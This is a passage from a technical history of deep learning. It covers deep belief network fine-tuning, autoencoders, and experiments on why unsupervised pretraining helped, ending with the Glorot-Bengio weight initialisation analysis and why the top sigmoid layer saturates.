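Hinton and colleagues acknowledge that contrastive divergence voids the guarantee, but they still find it reassuring that extra layers would help if each one were trained patiently enough. The course notes say more bluntly that the proof "only applies to unreal cases". Even where the proof holds, it concerns the probability of the images, and a better model of images is not necessarily better at telling a 4 from a 9, so the case for stacking has to rest on experiments.

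### Two kinds of fine-tuning

Greedy training leaves the lower layers poorly matched to the upper ones, since their weights were fixed before the upper layers existed. Fine-tuning corrects this, and the 2006 papers describe two ways to do it.

**The up-down algorithm** keeps the network generative. It first gives every lower layer separate upward and downward weights, which greedy training had kept equal. It then repeats three stages:

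- In the up-pass, the upward weights pick a state for every hidden unit, starting from a training image. Each downward weight then changes in proportion to h(v − p), where h is the state of the upper unit, v is the state of the lower unit, and p is the probability that the downward weights gave for the lower unit being on. This makes each layer better at reconstructing the one below.
- In the top RBM, a few steps of Gibbs sampling provide an ordinary contrastive divergence update.
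- In the down-pass, the downward weights generate states for all the lower layers, starting from where the Gibbs sampling stopped. The upward weights then change so that they recover these states better.

The method is a variant of the wake-sleep algorithm, whose down-pass starts from a pattern that the model generates freely. When two quite different hidden patterns could have produced the same image, wake-sleep tends to average them into a mixture that fits neither. The variant starts the down-pass near a real image, which largely avoids this averaging and also trains the upward weights on the kind of data they will process in use.

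Backpropagation on labels turns the stack into an ordinary classifier. The RBMs' upward weights and hidden biases become the starting weights and biases of a feedforward network. A new output layer with one unit per class goes on top, and backpropagation adjusts all the weights and biases to predict the labels. This training doesn't preserve the ability to generate images, so the result is no longer a model of the data. Papers of the period often call both this classifier and the generative network a DBN.

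Backpropagation was simpler than the up-down algorithm and became the usual choice for fine-tuning. The up-down algorithm was slow, but it produced a network that could generate images, so people could look at what the network had learned.

### The results on MNIST

Hinton and colleagues' up-down version had hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units and about 1.7 million weights. The top RBM took input from the second hidden layer and ten label units, so the model learned images and labels together. To classify a new digit, the program passed it up through the lower layers, turned on each label unit in turn and chose the label with the lowest free energy.

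Fine-tuning halved the network's test error but took far longer than the greedy pretraining. Pretraining took 30 epochs and a few hours per layer, on 44,000 of the training images, and gave a test error of 2.49%, worse than that of a good shallow network. Fine-tuning with the up-down algorithm for 300 epochs lowered the error to 1.39%. Hinton and colleagues then continued with all 60,000 training images and reached 1.25%, after about a week of computing in total.

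They compared this figure with results on the "permutation-invariant" version of the task, in which the learning method uses no information about image geometry, so shuffling the pixels in the same way in every image would not affect its performance.

| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| DBN with up-down fine-tuning | 1.25% |
| Support vector machine | 1.4% |
| Backpropagation, hidden layers of 500 and 300 units | 1.51% |
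| Backpropagation, one hidden layer of 800 units | 1.53% |
| Nearest neighbour | 2.8% |

The strongest competitor was the support vector machine, a method that separates classes by the widest possible margin. Hinton's earlier conference paper reported error rates of 1.1% or 1.0% for the best support vector machines, lower than the DBN's. Those figures probably came from machines trained on straightened digits, and straightening the digits requires knowledge of geometry.

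The error rates of 1.25% and 1.4% differ by only 15 images out of 10,000, about one standard error if the two tests are treated as independent. When Hinton and colleagues trained the final network for another six weeks, its test error varied between 1.12% and 1.31%. Its lead over backpropagation is 26 images or more, which is somewhat more convincing.

Convolutional networks, which unlike the DBN use the geometry of images, were better at recognizing digits. They had already reached 0.95% error with plain backpropagation, and 0.4% with extra training images made by distorting the originals. But the DBN showed that a fully connected network with three hidden layers could beat the best shallow ones, when deep networks had so far tended to do worse.

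The version fine-tuned on labels did about as well. In *Reducing the Dimensionality of Data with Neural Networks*, Hinton and Salakhutdinov (2006) pretrained the same three hidden layers for 100 epochs without labels, so the layers first learned features from the images alone. They then added ten output units and ran backpropagation for 77 epochs, with a very low learning rate to avoid disturbing the pretrained weights. The test error was 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for the best published result from a randomly initialized network.

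### Deep autoencoders

Most of that paper is about autoencoders. An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses the input into a short code and a decoder that reconstructs the input from that code. A good code of 30 numbers can replace an image of 784 pixels when storing, plotting or searching data. The idea dated from the 1980s, but deep autoencoders had been very hard to train. Large starting weights led to poor solutions, and small ones made the gradients in the early layers tiny.

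Hinton and Salakhutdinov pretrained a stack of RBMs that narrowed towards the top, then "unrolled" it into an encoder and a decoder. The encoder used the stack's upward weights, and the decoder started with the same weights, transposed and in reverse order. Backpropagation through the whole network then adjusted the two sets of weights independently to minimize the reconstruction error.

The clearest test used artificial images of curves, each determined by the six coordinates of three random points. The encoder had layers of 784, 400, 200, 100, 50, 25 and 6 units, and the decoder mirrored them, making eleven hidden layers. There were 20,000 training images and 10,000 test images. With pretraining, the network compressed each image to six numbers and reconstructed it almost perfectly. Without pretraining, it produced the average of the training images for every input, even after prolonged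 training.

An autoencoder with a single hidden layer of 532 units between the image and the code learned from random weights, but more slowly than with pretraining, so the failure came with depth. This failure was the most striking evidence for pretraining in 2006, because pretraining determined whether the deep network learned at all. However, the comparison used only small random weights of a fixed scale, so it does not show that every random start would fail.

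The paper compares the autoencoders with principal components analysis (PCA), the standard linear method, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Logistic PCA is a version better suited to pixels between 0 and 1. The errors below are average squared errors per image and are comparable only within a row.

| Images | Code length | Deep autoencoder | Logistic PCA | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
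| Curves | 6 | 1.44 | 7.64 | – |
| MNIST digits | 30 | 3.00 | 8.01 | 13.87 |
| Patches of faces | 30 | 126 | – | 135 |

On the curves, logistic PCA still had an error of 2.45 when it used 18 numbers instead of six. The autoencoder's advantage on faces was much smaller, though Hinton and Salakhutdinov argue that squared error understates it by giving little weight to the fine detail that people notice.

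They also trained an autoencoder on half of a collection of 804,414 news stories, using each story's counts of the 2,000 most common word stems. Its ten-number codes found other stories on the same topic more accurately than latent semantic analysis, a well-known search method based on PCA.

Depth by itself helped less than these results suggest. Among pretrained autoencoders with the same number of parameters, deeper ones reconstructed test images slightly better, but this advantage disappeared as the number of parameters increased. Hinton and Salakhutdinov also found that changing the learning rate, momentum, penalty on large weights or length of RBM training made no significant difference after fine-tuning. They concluded that the precise pretrained weights do not matter, as long as they lie in a good region. If so, another method might find such a region just as well as RBM training does.

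### Replacing the RBM

In 2007, Bengio and colleagues kept the greedy procedure but trained each layer as an autoencoder with one hidden layer. Once a layer was trained, they discarded its decoder and used its hidden activities as data for the next layer.

An autoencoder has a practical advantage over an RBM. Its loss is easy to compute, and backpropagation gives the exact gradient, so training needs no sampling and no partition function. For inputs x_k between 0 and 1 and reconstructions r_k, the loss is usually the cross-entropy

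−Σ_k [x_k log r_k + (1 − x_k) log(1 − r_k)]

The two methods are related mathematically. The likelihood gradient of an RBM can be written as a series, and CD-1 keeps the first two terms. The gradient of the reconstruction error roughly corresponds to keeping only one term.

Larochelle, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Exploring Strategies for Training Deep Neural Networks*, give a fuller version of the comparison, on MNIST with three hidden layers. Besides RBMs and autoencoders, they tested two other ways of pretraining:

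- **Supervised layer-by-layer training** attaches a temporary output layer to each new hidden layer and trains the pair to predict the labels. The gradient does not reach the layers below. The temporary output layer is then thrown away.
- **Logistic autoregression** predicts each input of a layer from all the others, with no hidden units at all. The weights of this very simple model then serve as the starting weights of a hidden layer.

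Every network went through the same final stage of backpropagation on the labels. In a second experiment, Larochelle and colleagues reduced the top hidden layer to 20 units.

| Pretraining | Test error | Test error, 20 top units | Training error, 20 top units |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBMs | 1.20% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Autoencoders | 1.41% | 1.65% | 0% |
| Logistic autoregression | 1.85% | – | – |
| Supervised, layer by layer | 2.04% | 1.89% | 0% |
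| None | 2.40% | 2.20% | 0.59% |
| None, one hidden layer | 1.93% | 5.00% | 3.6% |

Pretraining with RBMs worked slightly better than with autoencoders, but autoencoders gave about four fifths of the improvement that RBMs gave over a deep network without pretraining. The variational bound does not apply to autoencoders, so it cannot be the main reason stacking worked.

Training one layer at a time was not enough by itself. Supervised layer-by-layer training did worse than logistic autoregression, even though it used the labels and trained proper hidden layers. Larochelle and colleagues think the supervised method is too greedy. A layer trained to predict labels immediately may discard information that later layers could use, while a layer trained to represent its input tends to keep it.

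The experiment with 20 top units tested whether pretraining also makes the training error easier to reduce. With a large top layer, nearly every network fits the training images perfectly, because the last two layers can do this alone even if the layers below are poor. With only 20 units, the deep network without pretraining could no longer fit them perfectly. The next section examines how much of the benefit comes from easier optimization and how much from better generalization.

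These results come from one easy data set, and closely ranked methods often differ by only a few tenths of a percentage point. The evidence that unsupervised pretraining beats supervised pretraining is stronger than the evidence for the small lead of RBMs over autoencoders.

### Denoising autoencoders

An autoencoder whose hidden layer is at least as large as its input can reconstruct the input almost perfectly by copying it, without learning anything about the data. Small encoder weights keep the hidden units on the nearly linear middle part of the sigmoid, and large decoder weights then scale the values back up.

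RBMs are less prone to this because they are trained to make their reconstructions follow the same distribution as the data, rather than to reconstruct each input accurately. One image may be reconstructed as another, provided that such exchanges balance out over the data set.

Larochelle and colleagues discouraged copying by making the decoder use the transpose of the encoder's weight matrix. With tied weights, the decoder cannot have large weights while the encoder has small ones. Large weights still allow copying when the inputs are binary, but penalizing the size of the weights helps prevent it.

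In 2008, Pascal Vincent and colleagues introduced a more direct remedy, the denoising autoencoder. Before each training step, the program damages the input, for instance by setting random pixels to zero. The network receives the damaged input, but the loss compares its output with the original. Copying the input now reproduces the damage, so it no longer gives a low error. To restore a missing pixel in the middle of a pen stroke, the network has to infer it from the rest of the stroke, so the hidden units must learn how pixels depend on one another. Stacking works as before, except that each trained layer passes on its hidden activities for undamaged inputs.

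### The history compressor of 1991

Jürgen Schmidhuber maintains that he had the essential idea 15 years before the DBN. His history compressor, described in *Learning Unambiguous Reduced Sequence Descriptions*, is a stack of recurrent networks. The lowest network learns to predict its next input from the previous ones. When its predictions stop improving, its weights are frozen and a second network is added on top. The second network receives only the inputs that the first failed to predict, along with the times they occurred, and learns to predict those. Further levels are added in the same way.

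No information is lost, because anything a lower network predicts correctly can be reconstructed from its predictions. Each level usually receives a shorter sequence than the one below, so events that are far apart at the bottom are closer together at higher levels. Backpropagation then passes through fewer steps between them, which reduces the vanishing gradient problem.

The same paper shows how to compress two levels into one. The lower network learns to predict both its own next input and the upper network's internal state, until the upper network is hardly needed. Hochreiter, then Schmidhuber's student, ran the experiments. On a prediction task with gaps of 20 steps between related events, conventional recurrent networks made no progress in more than a million training sequences. The two-network version usually learned the task in fewer than 5,000.

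Schmidhuber (2019), in *Deep Learning*, a web page he has since updated, calls the DBN a similar method for more limited networks. He writes that its 2006 justification was essentially his own, namely that each level shortens the description of the data in the level below. The claim has some merit. As Hinton explained in his earlier conference paper, the negative of the variational bound is the expected length of a message that describes an example using its hidden pattern, so a higher bound means a shorter description.

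Both methods train one level at a time without labels, freeze it, and train the next on its output. Both also aim to make later supervised learning easier. But the history compressor works on sequences, and its levels pass on the inputs they failed to predict, whereas an RBM passes on learned features. The history compressor also lacks the final stage in which backpropagation adjusts all the layers of the stack together. The 1991 argument is that compression loses no information, while the 2006 argument is that a better prior makes the data more probable.

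It is well documented that Schmidhuber used unsupervised, level-by-level pretraining before the DBN, although Ballard's 1987 stack of autoencoders is older still. Schmidhuber's claim that the two justifications are essentially the same is only partly right. In one respect the history compressor is closer to current practice than the DBN, because large language models are also pretrained to predict the next item in a sequence.

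## Testing what pretraining contributed

Pretrained networks misread fewer new digits, but that result alone does not show why. By 2010 there were three explanations:

- **Conditioning.** Pretraining gives the weights a better size. The usual random weights are small, and pretraining enlarges them.
- **Optimization.** Pretraining starts the network at a point from which backpropagation can reach a lower training error.
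- **Regularization.** Pretraining steers the network towards solutions that carry over better to new examples, even if they fit the training data no better.

Each explanation leads to different predictions:

| Explanation | Training error with pretraining | Other predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | – | Random weights of the same sizes should work as well as pretrained ones |
| Optimization | Lower | Pretraining should not harm small networks |
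| Regularization | The same or higher | Test error should be lower at equal training error, and small networks may suffer |

More than one explanation can be right, but in 2007 Bengio and colleagues favoured the view that pretraining helps optimization. Their main evidence was the MNIST experiment with 20 top units, where a deep network needed pretraining to fit the training images perfectly. They also trained networks to predict the next month's return on cotton futures from 13 averages of past returns. Pretraining with RBMs reduced a deep network's classification error from 45.2% to 35.7% on the training examples and from 43.0% to 35.8% on the test examples.

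In *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010) used months of computing time on a cluster to test all three explanations. They mainly favored regularization.

### Depth and random seeds

Erhan and colleagues compared networks with one to five hidden layers of sigmoid units. They started some from random weights and pretrained others as stacks of RBMs or denoising autoencoders. The random weights were drawn uniformly between −1/√k and 1/√k, where k is the number of inputs to a unit. They trained the networks on the MNIST labels for 50 epochs, updating the weights after each image.

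Earlier comparisons had used only one or a few random seeds, the numbers that determine the random starting weights. Erhan and colleagues used ten seeds to choose the layer size, learning rate and other settings for each network depth, based on the error on a separate set of images. They then trained networks with up to 400 more seeds.

With pretraining, test error fell steadily from one hidden layer to four, but performance got worse at five. Without pretraining, test error rose beyond two hidden layers, and networks with five failed to train. Without pretraining, the spread of results across random seeds also grew sharply beyond two layers, while with it the spread stayed about the same up to four.

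The growing spread suggests that a randomly initialized deep network is more likely to end in a poor solution. All three explanations could account for that.

### Redrawing the weights

To test conditioning, Erhan and colleagues pretrained a network and made a histogram of the weights and biases in each layer. They then drew new values independently from these histograms and trained the network on the labels, starting from those values. The new values had the same mix of large and small weights as the pretrained network but not their arrangement. For example, a unit that detects a pen stroke might have large positive weights on neighbouring pixels, and redrawing scatters those weights over the image.

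The table gives the average test error on MNIST and its standard deviation across seeds.

| Starting weights | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Usual random range | 1.81% ± 0.07 | 1.77% ± 0.10 |
| Redrawn from the pretrained distribution | 1.94% ± 0.09 | 1.69% ± 0.11 |
| Pretrained | 1.41% ± 0.07 | 1.37% ± 0.09 |

With one hidden layer, redrawn weights did worse than the usual random ones. With two, they closed a fifth of the gap between random initialization and pretraining, 0.08 points out of 0.40. Erhan and colleagues call that difference "not significant" and count the experiment as evidence against conditioning. However, the standard deviations describe the spread among single networks, and an average over many networks is more precise. Their MNIST graphs rest on at least 50 seeds, and with that many seeds here, a difference of 0.08 would be nearly four standard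 errors. Redrawing probably helped a little at two layers, but most of the benefit of pretraining at these depths depended on how the weights were arranged.

### Evidence for regularization

Nearly every network fits the MNIST training images, so Erhan and colleagues measured the negative log probability that each network assigns to the correct label, which is a finer measure than the error rate. They plotted its test value against its training value after every epoch, for 400 networks with pretraining and 400 without, at depths of one, two and three hidden layers.

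At the same training loss, the pretrained networks consistently had a lower test loss than networks without pretraining. With two or three hidden layers, they also tended to finish with a higher training loss, as one would expect if pretraining acts as a regularizer. With one hidden layer, they finished with a lower training loss, which regularization does not explain. Erhan and colleagues suggest that each pretrained layer may lose some information about the label, making the training data harder to fit as layers are added.

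In networks with 25 to 800 units per layer, pretraining helped when the layers were large and hurt when they were small. A regularizer can hurt a small network because the network is already restricted, and restricting it further may leave it unable to do the task. It is hard to see why something that only aided optimization would hurt small networks. Erhan and colleagues also suggest that a small pretrained layer has room only for the main ways the images vary, which may not be the ones that distinguish the digits.

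Erhan and colleagues also reran the experiment with 20 top units. Bengio and colleagues had used early stopping, which ends training when the error on held-out images stops improving, so the networks without pretraining may have stopped before reaching their lowest training error. When Erhan and colleagues let the training continue, the pretrained networks ended with higher training loss but lower test loss than the networks without pretraining. This weakens the main MNIST evidence that pretraining helps optimization. It doesn't affect the cotton result, because they did not repeat that experiment.

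In another test, they pretrained the bottom layer, the bottom two layers, or all three layers of a three-layer network. On MNIST, pretraining more layers improved the network's performance on new digits but left it with a higher training loss after the same number of epochs.

Standard regularizers could not match these gains. Penalties on weight size helped a little on MNIST at best, far less than pretraining did.

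Erhan and colleagues chose the settings, including the learning rate and a penalty on large weights, separately for networks with and without pretraining. This weakens the comparisons of training loss, because different settings may explain part of the difference. They cannot easily explain why pretraining harmed small networks, so the layer-size experiment is more convincing evidence.

### Ten million examples

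The benefit of an ordinary regularizer shrinks as the training set grows, because the data increasingly determine the solution. Erhan and colleagues used InfiniteMNIST, a program that generates almost unlimited digit images by distorting those in MNIST, to test whether this also holds for pretraining. Networks without pretraining learned from 10 million labelled images. The pretrained networks used 2.5 million images for pretraining and 7.5 million labelled images for supervised training.

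In this setting every training image is new to the network, so the error on the next images is both a measure of performance on new data and the quantity that training reduces. If a pretrained network still has lower error after millions of examples, it has found a better solution to the training problem itself, which is evidence that pretraining helps optimization.

The advantage of pretraining lasted and, if anything, grew. Without pretraining, networks with three hidden layers did worse than networks with one, even with this much data. The best penalty on the size of the weights was zero, so ordinary regularization gave no further improvement.

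Erhan and colleagues then measured the errors of two trained networks, one with pretraining and one without, on all 10 million training images. The pretrained network did better throughout. They contrast this with ordinary MNIST, where pretrained networks had a higher training loss. But these two networks had only one hidden layer, and at that depth pretraining had lowered the training loss on ordinary MNIST too, so the comparison does not show that more data reversed the effect. The results for three hidden layers are better evidence, although all the InfiniteMNIST comparisons used a single random seed.

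### Basins of attraction and early examples

Erhan and colleagues reconcile these findings by looking at where training starts. The loss, as a function of the weights, has many minima. Each minimum has a basin of attraction, which is the set of starting points from which gradient descent reaches it. In their account, pretraining places the network in a particular basin, and the network stays there during training on labels.

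When examples are few, pretraining looks like regularization because it leads the network to basins that do well on new data but don't necessarily have the lowest training loss. When the supply of examples is practically unlimited, reducing training loss also reduces loss on new data, so the same effect looks like better optimization.

They also write this idea as a formula. Divide the possible weights into basins R_k, each with volume v_k. Let r_k be the probability that a random start falls in basin R_k, and π_k the probability that a pretrained start does. The probability density of starting at a point θ in that basin is then

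P(θ) = r_k / v_k without pretraining, and P(θ) = π_k / v_k with it.

A regularizer can be defined as −log P(θ), a penalty that is high for improbable weights θ. If 1% of random starts and 50% of pretrained ones fall in a given basin, pretraining lowers that basin's penalty by log 50, or about 3.9. The penalty is constant inside a basin, so it adds nothing to the gradient and affects training only through the choice of starting point. Nobody can compute these probabilities for a real network, and Erhan and colleagues offer the formula only as an illustration.

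They argue that training stays in one basin because the weights grow. Larger weights make the network more nonlinear, and the loss landscape around it develops more peaks and valleys. A small push can move the network into another basin early in training, but rarely later. The first examples should therefore have a disproportionate effect, and in a pretrained network those examples are unlabelled.

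To test this account, the researchers divided 10 million training images into ten blocks of a million. For each block in turn, they trained networks with ten different sets of fresh images in that block, kept the other blocks fixed, and measured how much the networks' outputs varied on a fixed set of test images. Early blocks influenced the outputs more than later ones, except that the last images had a strong influence because the learning rate stayed constant. The outputs of pretrained networks varied less. These results fit the account, but the networks had only one hidden layer.

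Erhan and colleagues also mapped the course of training for 50 networks with pretraining and 50 without, all with two hidden layers. They compared the networks' outputs rather than their weights, because reordering the hidden units changes the weights but not what the network computes. They joined each network's outputs for all the test images into one long list of numbers and plotted these lists in two dimensions.

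The networks with and without pretraining started in different regions and stayed there. Within each group, the networks moved together for about seven epochs, then separated and did not come close again. The pretrained networks ended up in a much smaller region than the others. Plotting so many numbers in two dimensions distorts distances, but the separation between the groups appeared with two different plotting methods.

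These networks may not have reached true minima. In a separate check on artificial images of shapes, Erhan and colleagues moved the weights of trained networks in seven random gradient directions, and the loss curves looked like those near a minimum. The weights can move in far more than seven directions, so they call these local minima "apparent".

### The weakness of the random baseline

The measured benefit of pretraining depends on the random initialization used for comparison. In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) found that the usual range for initial weights, −1/√k to 1/√k, was unsuitable for deep networks. In their simplified analysis, this range cuts the variance of the error signal to a third at every layer, even before the slope of the activation function reduces it further. Erhan and colleagues had used the same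 range. Both papers came from the same group in Montreal, and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both.

Glorot and Bengio trained networks with five hidden layers on MNIST from random weights. The test error was 2.21% with sigmoid units and the usual range of initial weights. It fell to 1.76% with tanh units, whose S-shaped curve runs from −1 to 1, and to 1.64% with tanh units and a corrected scale for the initial weights.

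Five-layer networks could therefore learn from random initial weights, even with sigmoid units and the old range. One possible reason for the different outcome is the length of training. Erhan and colleagues trained their networks for 50 epochs, which amounted to at most three million images. Glorot and Bengio chose their learning rates by the results after five million updates of ten images each, or 50 million images in total.

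The corrected scale mattered much more on a harder task with an unlimited supply of artificial images, where it cut the error of a five-layer tanh network from 27% to 16%. A poor random start can evidently hold a deep network back however much data it gets, so part of pretraining's lasting advantage in the InfiniteMNIST experiments may have come from a poorly initialized baseline. Glorot and Bengio conclude that good signal flow between layers removes "a good part" of the gap between pretrained and purely supervised networks.

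It may not remove all of it. Their best five-layer result, 1.64%, is still worse than the 1.37% that Erhan and colleagues got from two pretrained layers, though the studies differed in too many settings for an exact comparison.

The redrawing test is inconclusive because Erhan and colleagues reported it only for one and two hidden layers. The effects of an unsuitable weight scale compound from layer to layer, so shallow networks should suffer least, and at these depths networks trained well even without pretraining. The test shows that weight sizes cannot explain most of the 0.4-point improvement in shallow networks, but it provides little evidence about why error rose at three and four layers. The redrawn distribution also may not suit independent weights. Erhan and colleagues note that it contained unusually many extreme values, which might hurt a deep network.

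Redrawing the weights also destroys every arrangement among them, including those unrelated to the data. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) showed that such an arrangement alone can speed up training. They studied deep linear networks, whose units output their total input unchanged. Such a network can compute no more than a single layer can, but its gradients still vanish when the weights are small. Training then makes almost no progress for a long time before suddenly speeding up.

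Saxe and colleagues found that pretraining gives deep linear networks a faster start on MNIST than independent Gaussian random weights, even well-scaled ones. As with pretraining, learning time hardly increased with depth when the initial weights were random orthogonal matrices. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector it multiplies. A matrix of independent random weights can preserve lengths only on average, because it stretches some directions and shrinks others, and these distortions build up over many layers.

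Orthogonal weights contain no information about the training images. So part of pretraining's benefit may have come from well-conditioned weight matrices rather than from information about digits, and the redrawing test does not separate these two effects. The linear networks also show that training can seem stuck without being in a poor basin. When they have one hidden layer, every local minimum of the loss is a global minimum. The other points where the gradient is zero are saddle points, from which the loss still falls in some direction.

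This criticism weakens the case for optimization more than the case for regularization. In networks with one and two hidden layers, where the scale of the random initial weights matters least, pretraining lowered the test error by 0.4 points and also lowered test loss at equal training loss. Deeper networks failed without pretraining, but this is much weaker evidence that they needed it. A fairer experiment would compare pretrained, redrawn, orthogonal and correctly scaled random weights in networks of five or more layers, with the same amount of training for each. Even then, results on MNIST-like images might not carry over to other data, as Erhan and colleagues acknowledge.

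### Later interpretations

Researchers continued to interpret the results in both ways. The review *Representation Learning* (2012) distinguishes a regularization effect from an optimization effect and describes the regularization effect as clear for classifiers. *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima* (2012) places more emphasis on optimization and describes pretraining as a source of hints about what the intermediate layers should compute. Without these hints, the lower layers have to learn useful features for upper layers that have not yet learned to use them, while the upper layers have to learn from features that keep changing.

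The claim that random starts usually lead to poor basins has not held up as a general rule. In a shorter conference version of the 2010 study, Erhan, Courville and colleagues (2010) state that a deep network with random weights very probably starts in the basin of a poor minimum. But Wu, Zhu and E (2017), in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, compared minima with the same training error and found that the ones that generalize well have far larger basins, so random starts tend to reach them. Both claims may be true of the networks each group studied, because which basin a random start falls in depends on the network's design and the scale of its weights as well as on the sizes of the basins.

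A starting point can also act as a regularizer when the loss has no separate basins. *Universality in Transfer Learning for Linear Models* (2024) analyses linear regression that starts from pretrained weights. If there are more weights than examples, many solutions fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent ends at one close to its starting point. Depending on the noise in the data, this training can make the pretrained model better or worse. But once there are enough examples to determine a single solution, the starting point of a linear model no longer affects the result. This mechanism could therefore explain regularization on MNIST but not an advantage that lasts over 10 million examples.

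Some theoretical work doesn't model how training finds the weights. *On the Provable Advantage of Unsupervised Pretraining* (2023) assumes that training on labels finds the lowest training loss, and studies only the statistical benefit that a pretrained model can need fewer labelled examples.

Other recent work studies the starting point directly in single-index models, where the label depends on the input only through one weighted sum. Learning then means finding the right direction for the weights. Perfect alignment with that direction is an overlap of 1, but with 784 inputs a random direction typically has an overlap of only about 1/√784, or 0.036, so the first gradients are mostly noise.

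In *Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Pre-training and Transfer Learning via Single-Index Models*, Jones-McCormick, Jagannath and Sen (2025) prove that initialising a network with principal components analysis reduces the number of labelled examples needed. In one of their settings, a randomly initialised network stays trapped near a poor local minimum even with very large amounts of data. This is the closest formal counterpart to the basin argument of 2010, but it concerns a single-layer network and so cannot confirm the argument for deep ones.

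*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) uses the same kind of model to study how a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. Its analysis centers on the overlap between the dominant direction found in pretraining and the direction that determines the correct labels. A greater overlap makes pretraining a better starting point for the task.

Erhan and colleagues had stated the same condition, that pretraining helps only as far as the structure of the inputs is informative about the labels. In the 2007 experiments on the cotton data, for example, Bengio and colleagues let the labels influence the pretraining of the first layer, so that its features reflected the task as well as the inputs, and the test error fell further, from 35.8% to 31.4%.

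## Starting from random weights: weight scale and activation function

In the Montreal experiments, the networks without pretraining started from random weights that were too small for networks that deep. Glorot and Bengio derived a rule for how large the starting weights should be. This rule, together with a new activation function, soon allowed researchers to train networks with many layers from scratch.

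### Keeping the variance constant

For numbers with a mean of zero, the variance is the average of their squares, so it measures their typical size. Glorot and Bengio tracked the variance of the activations up through an untrained network and the variance of the error signals back down. They assumed zero biases, small total inputs and units such as tanh. Tanh has a slope of 1 near zero, so each unit outputs roughly its total input.

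On the way up, a unit adds up n_in products of a weight w and an activation z. If the weights are independent and both weights and activations have a mean of zero, each product has a variance of Var(w) × Var(z). The variances of the products add up:

Var(output) ≈ n_in × Var(w) × Var(z)

On the way down, a unit's error signal is the sum of the error signals of the n_out units it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight. Each layer therefore multiplies the variance of the activations by n_in × Var(w) and that of the error signals by n_out × Var(w). Keeping both constant requires

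n_in × Var(w) = 1 and n_out × Var(w) = 1

Both conditions can hold only if the two layers have the same width. Glorot and Bengio's compromise uses the average of the two widths:

Var(w) = 2 / (n_in + n_out)

A uniform distribution between −a and a has a variance of a²/3, so the rule amounts to drawing weights between −√6/√(n_in + n_out) and +√6/√(n_in + n_out). For a layer of 1,000 units feeding one of 800, the range is ±0.058. The variance of the activations is multiplied by 1.11, and that of the error signals by 0.89.

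The usual range, ±1/√n for a unit with n inputs, has a variance of 1/(3n), so with layers of equal width both factors are 1/3. After five layers, the variance of the activations has fallen to 1/243 of its original value, and a typical activation is about a sixteenth of its original size. With the corrected range, both factors are 1 and the variance doesn't shrink, at least in this linear approximation.

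Glorot and Bengio confirmed that error signals shrank on their way from the output to the input when the initial weights were drawn from the usual range. To their surprise, the gradients of the weights were about the same size in every layer at the start of training. Their formulas explain why. A weight's gradient is the activation below it times the error signal above it. Activations shrink on the way up and error signals shrink on the way down, so their product shrinks by the same factor in every layer.

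In the earlier chain of three sigmoid units, by contrast, the first weight had a much smaller gradient than the last. A sigmoid's output stays near ½ when its total input is small, so the activations did not shrink from layer to layer, and nothing offset the shrinking of the error signal as it passed backward.

As training went on, the weight gradients in different layers drifted apart and became larger in the lower layers, especially with the usual range of initial weights. A single learning rate then suits some layers better than others, and Glorot and Bengio suggest that this may slow training.

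### Tests with five hidden layers

Glorot and Bengio tested the rule on networks with five hidden layers of 1,000 units each. One dataset, Shapeset-3×2, provides an unlimited supply of artificial images, each containing one or two triangles, parallelograms or ellipses. The network has to name the shapes, and there are nine possible answers. The other datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and a set of tiny grey images from ImageNet, also in ten classes.

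Besides sigmoid and tanh units, they tried the softsign, x/(1 + |x|), which resembles tanh but flattens out more slowly. The table gives test errors.

| Activation function | Starting range | Shapeset | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Small ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | Usual | 82.61% | 2.21% | 57.28% | 70.66% |
| Tanh | Usual | 27.15% | 1.76% | 55.90% | 70.58% |
| Tanh | Corrected | 15.60% | 1.64% | 52.92% | 68.57% |
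| Softsign | Usual | 16.27% | 1.64% | 55.78% | 69.14% |
| Softsign | Corrected | 16.06% | 1.72% | 53.80% | 68.13% |

On CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet pictures, the corrected range lowered the error of tanh networks by 2 to 3 points, which was more than the small gain on MNIST but less than the large one on Shapeset. Methods that adapt the learning rate of each weight also helped tanh networks with the usual range, but less than the corrected range did. Softsign networks depended much less on the starting range.

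The sigmoid network learned almost nothing on Shapeset, where random guessing gives an error of 89%. Glorot and Bengio did not report results for sigmoid networks with the corrected range, so we cannot tell from the table how much of this failure the weight scale caused.

### Why the top sigmoid layer saturates

During training, Glorot and Bengio recorded the activations of each layer on a fixed set of 300 test images. In a sigmoid network with four hidden layers, the outputs of the top hidden layer soon fell almost to 0 and stayed there until about epoch 100. With five hidden layers, they stayed near 0 throughout training.

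In their explanation, the output layer multiplies the top hidden layer's activations h by its weights W and adds its biases b. Before the lower layers have learned anything, h varies from image to image in ways unrelated to the label. The biases quickly learn how common each class is, and Wh only adds noise to the resulting prediction. Gradient descent therefore shrinks Wh, partly by pushing h towards 0.

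This is harmless for a tanh unit, whose curve is steepest at an output of 0, but a sigmoid unit's curve flattens out there. The top sigmoid layer saturates, so almost no error signal gets past it and the layers below cannot learn the features that would make h useful.

Glorot and Bengio offer this as a hypothesis. It fits their observation that sigmoid networks pretrained with RBMs do not saturate in this way, because their lower layers produce useful features from the start.

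Sigmoid networks may also need much larger starting weights. Kumar's *On weight initialization in deep neural networks* extends the variance calculation to other activation functions and derives a standard deviation of about 3.6/√n for the sigmoid, six times that of the usual range. In a ten-layer network on CIFAR-10, training stalled with Glorot and Bengio's scale but was fast with the larger one. The derivation is shaky because it requires outputs with a variance of 1, while sigmoid outputs lie between 0 and 1 and so cannot have a variance above ¼. The experiment is better evidence, although it covers only one network.

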